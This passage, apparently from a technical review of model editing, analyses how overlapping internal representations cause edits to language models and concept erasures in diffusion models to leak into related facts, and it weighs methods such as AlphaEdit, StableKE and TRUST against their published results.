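For $n$ directions of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, the squared overlaps between all ordered pairs must still add up to at least $n(n-d)/d$. Shi and colleagues take this bound from work going back to the 1970s. For the three features in a plane, the bound is 1.5, which the 120-degree arrangement meets exactly.

This minimum applies to the whole collection, so superposition guarantees that some concepts leak, but not that any particular one does. Shi and colleagues, for example, describe a toy model in which sufficiently important features receive their own dimensions, less important ones share, and the least important are not represented. In terms of the previous formula, a concept with $h = 1$ could be edited in that matrix without leakage.

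### How much keys overlap in real language models

Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) gives this as the reason superposition is hard to measure in realistic data. Hu and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring $p$ itself, which needs only the keys of the subjects someone might edit.

They randomly chose 128 facts that all of their models could complete correctly, and recorded the key at the last token of each subject's name. They computed $p$ for every pair of keys in eleven models from the GPT-2, Pythia, GPT-J and Llama families, with up to 13 billion parameters. They found overlap in every layer of every model.

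The values of $p$ averaged about zero, and most were very close to it. But the distribution had heavy tails: large values were much more common than in a bell curve with the same spread. A typical edit would barely affect a typical unrelated fact, but a few pairs of facts would change almost as one.

The pairs below have the highest values in the first layer. Each figure is the share of an edit to the first subject that the second would receive.

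| Subjects | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Mayakovsky, Vladimir Bukovsky | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Mac OS X 10.1, Windows 8.1 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Ilya Nikolaevich Ulyanov, Nikolay Nekrasov | 0.74 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Hu and colleagues concluded that strongly overlapping facts are closely related in content. They wrote that if an editor changed Mayakovsky's native language to French in this layer, the model would give French as Bukovsky's native language too.

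Spelling is a simpler explanation. The researchers read each key at the last token of the name, and these names appear to end in the same token. GPT-J runs the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer in parallel, so the first feed-forward layer receives the last token before attention has added information about the rest of the name. Two names that end in the same token therefore have the same key in that layer, which would explain the values of exactly 1.00. A shared last token would also explain why Honda S2000 and Windows 2000 appear among GPT-J's top pairs, although only at 0.13.

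This kind of overlap is real, and an edit to the first layer would leak through it, but editing methods usually change deeper layers. In the layers of GPT-J that MEMIT edits, attention has already combined the parts of a name. Hu and colleagues also found overlaps in those layers, between different pairs, but their published list of cases covers only the first layer.

Their finding that overlap weakens as models grow rests on kurtosis, a statistic that is high when most values are close to the centre and a few are far from it. Kurtosis tended to rise with size within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, and to be higher in early layers than in late ones. But it does not measure the width of a distribution, so multiplying every $p$ by ten would leave it unchanged. A rise in kurtosis is equally consistent with most pairs barely overlapping and with a few extreme pairs standing out more sharply.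 In GPT-J, the largest of the four models whose top pairs they list, seven pairs had a value of 1.00 in both directions, and the next highest value was 0.13.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) gives better evidence that average overlap shrinks as models get wider. It studies the matrix that turns a model's final vector into a score for each possible next token, using one direction per token. Across four families of open models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the average squared overlap between these directions roughly halved with each doubling of the model's width. These are directions for output tokens, not the keys that ROME edits, so the result supports the trend but doesn't measure leakage.

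### How interference adds up

Someone who keeps a model up to date will edit it many times. Every edit adds its own term to the matrix, so after $n$ edits the value of another key $k_j$ has changed by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(k_{e_i}, k_j)\,\delta_i$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change that edit $i$ makes to its own target. The same sum applies to facts that earlier edits inserted. Each later edit disturbs them a little, and only the most recent one is certain to be intact.

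Hu and colleagues wrote that this interference accumulates linearly and eventually tends toward infinity, and they called superposition the fundamental reason why repeated editing fails. But the sum grows in proportion to $n$ only if the contributions point in the same direction. If 100 edits each pass on 1% of their change in the same direction, the total is as large as one full edit. If the directions are random, the contributions partly cancel and the total is typically about 10% of an edit, because it grows with the square root of $n$. The finding that $p$ averages about zero makes the slower growth more likely, although interference from edits that all insert similar answers could still add up faster.

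Hu and colleagues tested this effect by repeatedly editing GPT-J with ROME and tracking its confidence in unrelated facts. That confidence declined until the model no longer gave the right answers. This matches their formula's prediction, but the experiment did not separate interference between keys from other effects of repeated editing, such as growth in the size of the edited weights.

### A budget for edits

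In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Guo (2026) tried to calculate how many edits a model can take. The thesis starts from a proof that perfect specificity and perfect generalization are incompatible when a matrix stores more features ($n$) than it has dimensions ($d$). Leaving the other $n - 1$ features unchanged imposes $n - 1$ conditions on each row of the edit, but the row has only $d - 1$ numbers left to adjust once it satisfies the edit itself. If $n$ is larger than $d$, there are generally too many conditions to meet, as in the example with three keys in two dimensions.

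In the proof, "generalization" means only that the edited key returns its new value, which is closer to what most researchers call reliability. The edit does not have to carry over to rewordings of the fact. The conflict is more basic than the theorem's name suggests, because it arises even for an edit that works on only one prompt.

Guo then estimates the average disturbance from one edit and asks how many edits it takes to exceed a tolerance $\tau$. The answer is a budget of

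$$K^* = \frac{\tau\sqrt{d}}{c\,\eta\,(1 - 1/\alpha)}$$

Here $\eta$ is the average size of an edit, $c$ sets how strongly features overlap, and $\alpha$ is the ratio $n/d$. For Llama-2 7B, Guo uses $d = 4096$, $\alpha = 2.1$, $c = 1.10$, $\eta = 0.87$ and $\tau = 0.1$, which gives about 13 edits. This number grows with the square root of $d$, so a model would have to be four times as wide to take twice as many edits.

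Guo's calculation mistakes an upper limit for a lower one. The theorem assumes that no overlap between two features exceeds $c/\sqrt{d}$, but the proof then treats $c/\sqrt{d}$ as the minimum average overlap. When there are more features than dimensions, the squared overlaps must reach a certain total, but a few large overlaps could supply most of it and leave the average well below Guo's figure. The upper limit also looks unrealistically low. It is about 0.017 for Llama-2 7B, whereas Hu and colleagues found values near 1 in several models, though they measured overlap differently.

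The $\sqrt{d}$ limit also depends on interference growing linearly with the number of edits. In Guo's proof, however, the variance of the total interference grows in proportion to the number of edits, as happens when contributions partly cancel. The typical disturbance would then grow with the square root of that number, and the limit would be proportional to $d$. With the same figures for Llama-2 7B, the limit would be about 85 edits instead of 13.

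Finally, 4,096 is the length of the vector passed between layers in Llama-2 7B, but the keys that ROME edits are inside the feed-forward layers, where vectors have 11,008 dimensions. Using that number raises the original budget to about 21.

Guo tested the prediction on Llama-2 7B by checking how many of 5,000 trivia facts the model retained after a series of edits.

| Edits | Retained after ROME | Retained after MEMIT |
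|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| 5 | 96.2% | 97.8% |
| 10 | 90.8% | 94.7% |
| 15 | 84.1% | 90.4% |
| 25 | 74.3% | 83.7% |
| 50 | 58.1% | 72.9% |

With ROME, retention fell below 90% between 10 and 15 edits, close to the predicted 13. But Guo chose the tolerance $\tau$ to match the point where retention measurably declines, so this agreement is weaker evidence for the formula than an independent prediction would be. The formula would have predicted 6 edits with a tolerance of 0.05 and 19 with a tolerance of 0.15. For MEMIT, which spread its edits over three layers, it predicted about 38 edits, but retention was already below 90% at 25.

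The comparison between models is more informative. The predicted budget rose from 4.7 edits for GPT-2 Small to 12.8 for Llama-2 7B, and the observed budget rose from about 5 to about 13, with two other models in between. Wider models evidently tolerated more edits, and over this range the number grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the width.

The budget applies to edits that each change one direction of the matrix. Guo estimates that a joint update along $r$ directions can hold up to about $r$ times as many edits, so the budget does not conflict with MEMIT's insertion of 10,000 facts into GPT-J in one batch.

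### A lower bound for erasing concepts from image models

ROME's formula does not describe fine-tuning or the many erasure methods that change an image model in other ways. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) looks for a limit that would apply to all of these methods. It starts from the network's activations, the vectors the network computes while generating an image, rather than from its weights.

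For each prompt, they take the output of one cross-attention layer of Stable Diffusion v1.4, halfway through the removal of noise, and average it over the image. This gives one vector per prompt. A concept's *activation region* consists of the vectors of all prompts whose pictures show that concept, with a margin of radius $\rho$ around each. The regions for "horse" and "donkey" overlap if prompts for the two produce similar vectors. The theorem states that

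$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\kappa$ | The entanglement coefficient, or the fraction of the target's activation region that other concepts share |
| $\varepsilon$ | The highest probability, for any prompt at all, that the edited model still draws the target |
| $L$ | The most that the probability of drawing a concept can change per unit of distance between activations |
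| $\gamma$ | The limit that an editor sets on how far the edit moves the activations of non-target prompts, on average |

Complete erasure means $\varepsilon = 0$. By the theorem, the edit must then move other concepts' activations by at least $\kappa/L$ on average, so if there is any overlap, an edit cannot completely erase one concept and leave the others unchanged. A less thorough erasure allows a smaller $\gamma$.

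The proof takes three steps.

1. Before the edit, a prompt in the target's region produces the target. Afterwards, it does so with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$. The probability has fallen by at least $1-\varepsilon$, so the activation must have moved by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$.
2. A fraction $\kappa$ of the target's region also belongs to other concepts. Non-target prompts whose activations fall in this shared part move by at least the same distance.
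3. If at least a fraction $\kappa$ of all non-target prompts fall there, the average movement over non-target prompts is at least $\kappa$ times that distance.

The problem is in the third step, because $\kappa$ is a share of the target's region, but the average runs over prompts for all the other concepts. To connect the two, Wang and colleagues assume in an appendix that a non-target prompt lands in the shared part with a probability of at least $\kappa$, a condition they call mass-volume regularity. They justify it by supposing that prompts spread roughly evenly over each concept's region. But an even spread gives a different probability. If the target's region has a volume of 1, the shared part a volume of 0.8, and the other concepts a combined volume of 100, then $\kappa$ is 80%, but only 0.8% of evenly spread non-target prompts would land in the shared part.

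For horses, Wang and colleagues estimated $\kappa$ at 0.81 by counting how many horse activations lay close to one from a neighbouring concept. Individual neighbours covered from 22% of the horse region (mules) to 78% (mares). If all the regions were the same size, about half of the prompts for the seven neighbours would land in the horse region. The share would be about 5% when averaged over all 64 non-target concepts in the paper's vocabulary, assuming the other 57 don't overlap with the horse region.

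A rough numerical check shows the difference. Wang and colleagues estimated $L$ at about 0.174, so erasing horses with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ should move other concepts by at least 4.4 units on average. When they erased horses with STEREO, a method designed to resist indirect prompts, neighbours moved by about 9.0 units and unrelated controls by 2.1. If the 57 remaining concepts moved as little as the controls, the overall average would be about 2.9, below the bound. This does not quite refute the theorem, because $\varepsilon$ covers every possible prompt, and some untested prompt might still produce a horse nearly 40% of the time. If a share of 5% replaces $\kappa$, the bound drops to 0.3, well below the estimated average of 2.9 for STEREO.

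The second step extends the required movement from horse prompts to any prompt whose activation lies within the margin. This step also has a gap, because two prompts with similar activations can have quite different words, and an edit to the matrices that process text might move only one of them. Wang and colleagues found that overlap at the text stage depends on the encoder. Nine of ten concepts overlapped in the encoder for SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, but none of the five they tested overlapped in the T5 encoder for FLUX, a newer image model.

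The constant $L$ weakens the bound further for concepts that lie close together. Suppose that a horse prompt always produces a horse, that a donkey prompt never does, and that their activations are a distance $r$ apart. Over that distance, the probability of producing a horse falls from 1 to 0, so $L$ must be at least $1/r$. The theorem therefore guarantees a movement, $(1-\varepsilon)/L$, of at most $r$. This guarantee is very small when the model distinguishes concepts whose activations are nearly identical.

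The theorem also does not limit the damage that a user would see. $L$ caps how much a picture can change when an activation moves by a given distance, but it sets no minimum. A donkey prompt's activation could move by $\gamma$ and the picture could still show a good donkey.

The value of $\kappa$ for a concept also depends on the layer and denoising step at which it is measured. For castles, it was 0.27 at the layer and step that Wang and colleagues chose, 0.77 at an earlier step, and between 0 and 0.39 at other layers. The ranking of concepts was more stable. $L$ covers everything the network does apart from the probed layer. The proof needs it to hold between the original model and the edited one, but Wang and colleagues estimated it only by comparing different prompts in the unedited model. An edit that removed horses at a later stage, without changing the probed layer, would break that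 assumption.

The qualitative conclusion holds despite most of these objections. If some non-target prompts share the target's activations and the smoothness assumption holds, no edit can erase the target completely and leave all of those activations unchanged. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' comparison of thirteen erasure methods, none of which combined strong erasure with strong preservation of neighbours. The proof gives much less support for the linear dependence on $\kappa$. An earlier theorem by Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, also states that erasure lowers image quality, and lowers it more when concepts are entangled, but they only sketch the proof and do not specify the theorem's constants.

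### Why unavoidable leakage can still be small

None of these results proves that leakage must be large. In a matrix with 10,000 dimensions and a million keys, the squared fractions for an average edit add up to at least 99. If the edit spread this evenly, each of the other keys would receive about 1% of the change. Adding more keys would hardly alter that figure, because the total would grow along with the number of keys sharing it. A language model outputs the highest-scoring answer, so a 1% disturbance would rarely change its output.

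The risk comes from uneven spreading. The same total could consist of about a hundred concepts that change almost completely and a million that do not change at all. The heavy tails that Hu and colleagues found suggest that real models fall between these extremes. An edit could then score very well on average over many unrelated prompts while badly damaging a few neighbouring concepts. Uneven spreading also means that an editor may not need to protect everything, and some methods try to confine the edit to directions that important keys hardly use.

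*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) argues that the harm from overlap while a model is running depends on how often and how strongly two concepts are active together, as well as on the angle between their directions. Two concepts that never occur in the same input can share a direction with little harm, and overlap may even help when concepts often occur together.

That reassurance applies less well to editing. When a model reads a text, interference arises when two features are present at once. But an edit changes the matrix, and the change remains for every later input. If the keys for Mayakovsky and Bukovsky overlap in the edited layer, editing Mayakovsky's native language will alter the layer's output for Bukovsky, even in a text that never mentions Mayakovsky.

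## The case for constraining edits and moving related concepts together

Many researchers accept that concepts overlap inside a model but do not conclude that edits must do serious damage. An editor can choose which directions of a matrix an edit uses, and therefore which concepts it disturbs. The editor can also make an edit more complete by changing the wordings, consequences and related concepts that belong with the target along with the target itself.

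### Moving an edit into unused directions

ROME and MEMIT weigh the error on a new fact against the errors on old ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) aims to remove this trade-off by restricting edits to the *null space* of existing facts' keys, which is the set of directions orthogonal to those keys. The method handles each edited matrix in five steps.

1. It collects keys for the facts to protect, usually from 100,000 facts drawn at random from Wikipedia. These keys are the columns of a matrix $K_0$.
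2. It multiplies $K_0$ by its own transpose. The result, $K_0K_0^T$, is much smaller than $K_0$ but has the same null space.
3. It splits $K_0K_0^T$ into perpendicular directions (eigenvectors), each with a number (its eigenvalue) that measures how much the protected keys use that direction. It keeps only the directions whose eigenvalue is at most 0.01. If these are the columns of $\hat{U}$, then $P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^T$ is a matrix that removes everything outside them.
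4. It replaces the edit $\Delta$ with $\Delta P$. Because $PK_0 = 0$, it follows that $(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$, so every protected key still returns its old value.
5. It finds the edit that minimizes

$$\|(W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2$$

Here $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the new keys and values. The second term limits the size of the edit, and the third protects $K_p$, the keys of facts that earlier edits inserted. The solution looks much like MEMIT's:

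$$\Delta P = RK_1^TP\,(K_pK_p^TP + K_1K_1^TP + I)^{-1}$$

As before, $R$ holds the differences between the target values and the current ones. The matrix $P$ doesn't depend on the new facts, so the editor computes it once and reuses it for every edit.

The proof in step 4 requires eigenvalues of exactly zero, which real models rarely have. The cut-off of 0.01 therefore counts directions that the protected keys barely use as free, so the protected values can still move slightly. This is how AlphaEdit handles having more keys than dimensions, when no direction is completely free but some may be nearly free.

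The restriction can force a larger edit. Suppose keys consist of three numbers, the outputs for (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 1, 0) should stay fixed, and an edit should raise the output for (0.98, 0, 0.2) by 1. The protected keys span the first two dimensions, so the edit can change only the third weight. The edited key's third number is only 0.2, so the edit must add 5 to that weight. Without the restriction, the smallest edit would add about (0.98, 0, 0.2) to the weights.

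| Key | Change from the unrestricted edit | Change from the restricted edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edited (0.98, 0, 0.2) | 1 | 1 |
| Protected (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.78 | 0 |
| Protected (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Unlisted (0, 0.995, 0.1) | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The restriction protects the neighbour completely, but the unlisted key, which is almost at right angles to the edited one, now receives half of the change instead of 2%. This side effect is larger when the edited key is closer to the protected ones. If the edited key had 0.02 in the third dimension, the weight would be 50, and the unlisted key would change five times as much as the target. The example leaves out AlphaEdit's penalty on the size of the edit, which limits such weights but also weakens the edit.

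### How well the protection holds

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), one batch after another.

| Method | New answer to the exact prompt | New answer to a rewording | Right answer for neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

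AlphaEdit did much better than the older methods, but its score on neighbours still fell by about 22 points. The proof does not rule this out because it covers only the sampled keys, and a random sample of Wikipedia facts might not include the neighbours of each edited subject.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated this experiment with almost the same three scores, then continued to 10,000 edits on four models. At 5,000 edits, all four gave the new answer to only 48% or 49% of the exact prompts, which is no better than guessing because the test compares two answers. But by 10,000 edits, GPT-J was back at 97.8% and Llama 3 at 69.4%. Further editing is unlikely to repair a broken model, so a fault in the evaluation may explain part of the dip, though they leave that question open. Their tests of general ability give a clearer sign of damage. On MMLU,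 an exam in many subjects, Llama 3's score fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 over the 10,000 edits. They call the protection "bounded rather than unconditional".

How well the method works also depends on the model's design. In Qwen2.5-3B, 2,000 edits succeeded 99.8% of the time and lowered the score on neighbours by 4 points. In Gemma-2-2B, they succeeded 45% of the time and lowered it by 31 points. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the gap comes from an extra normalization step in Gemma-2, which rescales what the edited layer adds. They also report a failure on Phi-3, but the unedited Phi-3 already preferred the false answer 46% of the time, compared with 8% to 22% for most of the other models, so the test may not have worked properly on it.

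### Preserving the other possible answers

An editor can also restrain an edit through the model's outputs instead of its keys, as *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) does for fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards any change that makes the new answer more likely, including one that rearranges the probabilities of all the other words. It also keeps updating the model when the answer is already nearly certain.

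KLOD, published in August 2026, stops raising the new answer's probability once it reaches a set level, 85% in the main experiments. It also penalizes changes in how the remaining probability is divided among the other words. Suppose a model gives Paris 80% and London 20% as the city of the Louvre, and an edit raises Rome from almost nothing to 85%. The remaining 15% should be split in the same proportions, with 12% for Paris and 3% for London. A third term keeps the model's predictions at earlier points in the prompt unchanged.

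Jeong and colleagues trained Llama 3 on 3,000 CounterFact edits, changing one matrix in one layer. Both KLOD and LocFT-BF, an earlier fine-tuning method that changes the same matrix, inserted more than 99% of the new answers. KLOD left 44.8% of predictions on unrelated prompts unchanged, compared with 1.9% for LocFT-BF. The model's average score on five general tests fell from 62.1 to 60.8 with KLOD and to 41.9 with LocFT-BF.

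KLOD's success on unrelated prompts is notable because its preservation terms apply only to the prompts used for the edits. But more than half of the tested predictions still changed, and Jeong and colleagues say that the method reduces the loss but does not eliminate it. On Llama 3, KLOD also gave the new answer to fewer rewordings than LocFT-BF did (47% compared with 56%). On Qwen2.5-7B, KLOD did better than LocFT-BF on both measures, although only 29% of predictions on unrelated prompts stayed the same.

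### Selected weights and gates in image models

In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) restricted concept erasure in image models to individual weights in the cross-attention layers. Their method, TRUST, generates pictures of the target and calculates how strongly each weight affects the match between picture and prompt, as scored by CLIP. It changes only weights whose effect is more than two standard deviations above the average. An earlier method, SalUn, selects its weights once, before training starts. Mansi and colleagues found that the relevant set changes after every training step, so TRUST reselects the weights after each step.

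TRUST also trains the model to keep its behaviour on 1,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes. After an erasure from Stable Diffusion v1.5, FID on COCO captions, a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, changed by only 0.016, compared with 1.28 for UCE and 27.31 for SalUn. But the test captions came from the same collection as the photographs used to preserve the model. The result shows that ordinary pictures stayed good, but it is weaker evidence that the model preserved concepts close to the erased one.

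Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) argued in *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate* that changing the cross-attention matrices may never be enough to preserve a diverse set of concepts, because any such change is linear. They added a nonlinear gate instead. In the earlier example with the keys (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), no change to the matrix could alter the output for the first key and leave the other two outputs the same, but a gate that applies the change only when a key's first number is above 0.9 could. The keys do not need to be at right angles, because a gate only has to tell them apart.

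Lee and colleagues erased 100 artists' styles at once and report that the model could still produce a diverse range of other concepts. But their method adds a new component, the gate, so it is a borderline case of model editing as defined here.

A gate can also make mistakes. *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Using Training-Free Gated Low-Rank Adaptation* describes GLoCE, whose gate should open only for the target concept. Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested it on dog breeds. After they erased the bluetick hound, a classifier recognized other breeds in 74% of their pictures, down from 100%, and still recognized the bluetick in 28%. After they erased the Chesapeake Bay retriever, the classifier still recognized it in 84%. The gate worked less well when the target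 had many close relatives.

Most of these tests used versions of Stable Diffusion that are several years old. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) reports successful erasure in Z-Image, a recent model with a different design, by training only a layer that processes the text. It also reports that unrelated details such as background and pose changed less when the erasure acted only on the words for the concept, not on the marker at the end of the prompt.

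### Training on what surrounds a fact

These restrictions aim to prevent leakage. They do not make an edit more complete and may make it less complete, because a narrower change is less likely to carry over to rewordings of the fact and to its consequences. Wei and colleagues took the opposite approach with StableKE, which fine-tunes the model on much more text about the fact.

The StableKE paper gives the example of the British prime minister changing from Liz Truss to Rishi Sunak in 2022. The method uses ChatGPT to produce two kinds of training text.

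- *Paraphrases* of the new answer teach the model that the fact does not depend on one wording. Each one is paired with the question of who the prime minister is.
- *Enriched descriptions* cover both the old answer and the new one. ChatGPT writes several versions of a short text about Truss and another about Sunak from entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The model then learns to produce these texts when someone asks it to describe either person.

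The descriptions repeat facts about Truss that the model had already learned and that the edit should not change. They also supply facts about Sunak that the model needs to answer questions such as "Where was the British prime minister born?".

Wei and colleagues made 1,000 edits to Vicuna, an open language model, and gave each method the batch size that suited it best.

| Measure | Plain fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | StableKE |
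|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer to the exact question | 8.5% | 6.1% | 41.4% | 89.4% |
| New answer to a rewording | 8.8% | 4.9% | 44.0% | 83.8% |
| Two-step questions | 1.6% | 0.2% | 10.4% | 28.8% |
| Other facts about the old answer | 4.8% | 0.0% | 24.9% | 87.0% |
| Other facts about the new answer | 5.8% | 0.0% | 19.0% | 83.8% |
| MMLU | 41.4% | 23.3% | 25.2% | 42.5% |

The first two rows are good evidence that varied training text makes an edit more complete. With fewer than two paraphrases per fact, the smaller of two Vicuna models did poorly, but its accuracy rose quickly between two and five. The method also worked on GPT-3.5, which Wei and colleagues could train only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. After an edit of 16 facts, the model answered 94% of reworded questions correctly, compared with 6% after plain fine-tuning.

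The scores for other facts are harder to interpret. Wei and colleagues use them to measure whether unrelated knowledge survives, but the questions are about the same people and things that StableKE's descriptions cover. A model trained on several texts about Truss should be able to output her birthplace. The other methods did not use these texts, so the comparison does not show that StableKE protects facts outside its training text. MMLU is a fairer test of that, and StableKE scored only about one point higher on it than plain fine-tuning.

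StableKE's edits were also far from complete. The model could answer both parts of a two-step question separately in about 77% of cases, but answered the combined question correctly in only 29%. For example, it could answer who the prime minister was and where Sunak was born, but often failed to answer where the prime minister was born. Performance also declined when Wei and colleagues made the edits in sequence instead of all at once.

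### Choosing what replaces an erased concept

Erasing a concept from an image model requires choosing what should appear in its place. Many methods use an empty prompt or a generic phrase such as "a photo" for every erased concept. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (January 2025) tests how this choice affects other concepts. The researchers chose 25 concepts in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. They erased one concept at a time, generated 500 images for each of the 25, and counted how often the right concept was among a classifier's top five predictions.

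When an empty prompt replaced the erased concept, most of the damage stayed within that concept's group. For example, erasing the English springer made the model worse at drawing other spaniels and setters but barely changed how it drew trucks and trombones. However, the model got worse at drawing bell cotes (small shelters for church bells) and oboes whichever concept the researchers erased. It had drawn these two correctly only about 60% of the time before any erasure. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the fragile concepts were the bell cote and the projector.

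The researchers then compared seven replacements for the same target.

| Replacement | Erasure of the target | Effect on other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| A synonym | Least effective | Smallest |
| A close relative, such as a Clumber spaniel for an English springer | Effective | Small |
| An unrelated concept | Effective | Similar to an empty prompt |
| An empty prompt | Effective | Largest among related concepts |

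The formula for interference may explain why replacing a concept with a close relative works well. Another concept receives a fraction $p$ of the change made to the target. Replacing a springer with a similar spaniel makes that change smaller, so every leak shrinks in proportion, even though $p$ stays the same. The formula is exact only for linear edits such as UCE's, but fine-tuning probably follows a similar pattern.

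Choosing replacements by hand would take too long for a large set of targets, so the paper introduces AGE, a method that searches for them during training. AGE looks for a replacement, or a mixture of several, that differs from the target but is highly sensitive to the erasure, and it trains the model to keep drawing that replacement correctly. In one test, AGE erased five of ten easily recognized objects at once. The classifier then recognized the other five in 73.6% of images, compared with 78.0% before the erasure. With UCE, the figure was 23.4%. UCE had performed much better in its original test, but that test erased one object at a time.

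The measured effects were mostly on closely related concepts, but the test had few concepts at intermediate distances. Its groups are far apart and the members of each group are similar, so it cannot show whether erasing "spaniel" affects images of wolves or foxes. The classifier would also not detect a loss of image quality that left the subject recognizable.

Sometimes related concepts should change together with the target. Han, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *GrOCE* that erasing "bear" can leave "grizzly" and "polar bear" intact. Their method links words into a network by the similarity of their text vectors, finds a cluster around the target, and removes the whole cluster from the prompt's vectors. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it isn't model editing in the sense used here, but an editor could choose a group of targets the same way. Whether losing pandas along with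 bears counts as leakage depends on the intended scope, as with the lynx and the green cats.

### Staying stable over long runs

Restricting each edit may not be enough if thousands of small disturbances add up. Some recent editors still work over very long sequences of edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a step that several of these editors share, which it calls *lifelong normalization*.

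For each new fact, the editor calculates a gradient, which gives the direction in which the matrix's output should move. It keeps a running average of the gradients from all edits so far and a measure of their spread. It subtracts the average from each new gradient, divides by the spread, and uses the result to calculate a change to the matrix, with a penalty on large changes.

Subtracting the average removes the part that all the gradients share. Interference accumulates fastest when many edits push in the same direction, so the interference that remains mostly grows more slowly. Ma and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, updates for unrelated facts approach right angles to one another on average and stay limited in size. One assumption is that the gradients' average and spread change less and less as editing continues. They could not check this directly, but their running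 estimates did change less over time.

They also found that early edits can help later ones. Models edited on a full sequence did better on its second half than models edited only on that half, apparently because the editor had better estimates of the average and spread by then. Their editor, StableEdit, therefore begins with a few warm-up edits.

The results below are for Llama 3 after 20,000 edits from zsRE. UltraEdit and StableEdit use lifelong normalization.

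| Method | Exact question | Rewording | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 36.8% | 35.8% | 38.9% |
| MEMIT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 86.1% | 81.2% | 26.3% |
| UltraEdit | 90.1% | 87.4% | 49.5% |
| StableEdit | 90.6% | 88.4% | 48.2% |

On another set of facts, StableEdit still inserted 72% of the new answers in a run of 500,000 edits, and Ma and colleagues continued some runs to 2 million. This is strong evidence against the claim that repeated edits must eventually ruin any model through interference.

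The score in the last column is not evidence that the edits were isolated. It cannot be the share of unchanged outputs, because the unedited model would then score 100%. It also rose after editing, from 0.3% to 69.2% on a set of fact-checking questions. The edits probably taught the model how to answer that type of question, which is useful but is still a change outside the target. Jeong and colleagues did count unchanged predictions on unrelated prompts for UltraEdit, after only 3,000 edits to Llama 3. The share was 6% on CounterFact and 35% on zsRE. The model's average on general tests fell by just over one point, so an editor can evidently preserve a model's general performance while changing many of its individual answers.

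The role of normalization is also less clear than the paper's summary suggests. Ma and colleagues write that removing it causes performance to collapse. But when they removed it from StableEdit on Mistral 7B, the scores were almost identical to those of the unedited model, because the edits were too small to insert the facts or damage the model. This shows that StableEdit needs normalization to insert facts, but not that normalization protects the rest of the model.

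### Concepts that nobody listed

The main objection to this approach is that an editor can protect only what is on a list or in a sample. AlphaEdit protects the directions used by its sampled Wikipedia facts, TRUST relies on a collection of photographs, and UCE's preservation set has the same limitation. Suresh and Hariharan note that AlphaEdit calculates its free directions once, from a fixed sample, so the guarantee covers only that snapshot. Protection can even increase the damage to an unlisted concept by pushing the edit towards it, as the three-dimensional example showed.

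Making the list longer doesn't fully solve the problem. If the editor in that example added the unlisted key (0, 0.995, 0.1) to the protected ones, the three keys would span all three dimensions, leaving no direction free. Any edit that inserted the new value would then disturb at least one protected key. In a real model, a longer list raises the eigenvalues and leaves fewer directions below the cut-off.

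Defenders can reply that a sample has to cover the directions a model uses, not every concept. In the example, the key (0.6, 0.8, 0) is not on any list, but the restricted edit leaves it unchanged because it lies in the same plane as the two protected keys. If 100,000 varied facts cover nearly all the directions that matter, they also protect millions of unsampled facts. This argument is strongest for concepts that resemble many others. It is weaker for rare concepts and for close neighbours that differ from the target mainly in directions the sample misses.

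Researchers usually find close neighbours automatically so that edits can preserve them. AGE searches for sensitive concepts during training, and CLaRE, a measure of how much facts overlap inside a model, can also help choose a preservation set. Shi and colleagues start with a large pool of candidates, such as Wikipedia article titles, and select those whose text vectors are most similar to the target's. They then discard abstract or obscure concepts and rank the rest by visual similarity. Their method restores the parts of these neighbours' representations that the erasure would weaken.

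In their tests on two flowers and two dog breeds, a classifier recognized 76% to 84% of the pictures of other flowers or breeds after an erasure, compared with 74% to 79% for GLoCE and 49% to 62% for UCE. Searching for neighbours therefore helped, but the classifier still failed to recognize between a sixth and a quarter of the pictures of related concepts.

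## The case for keeping new knowledge outside the weights

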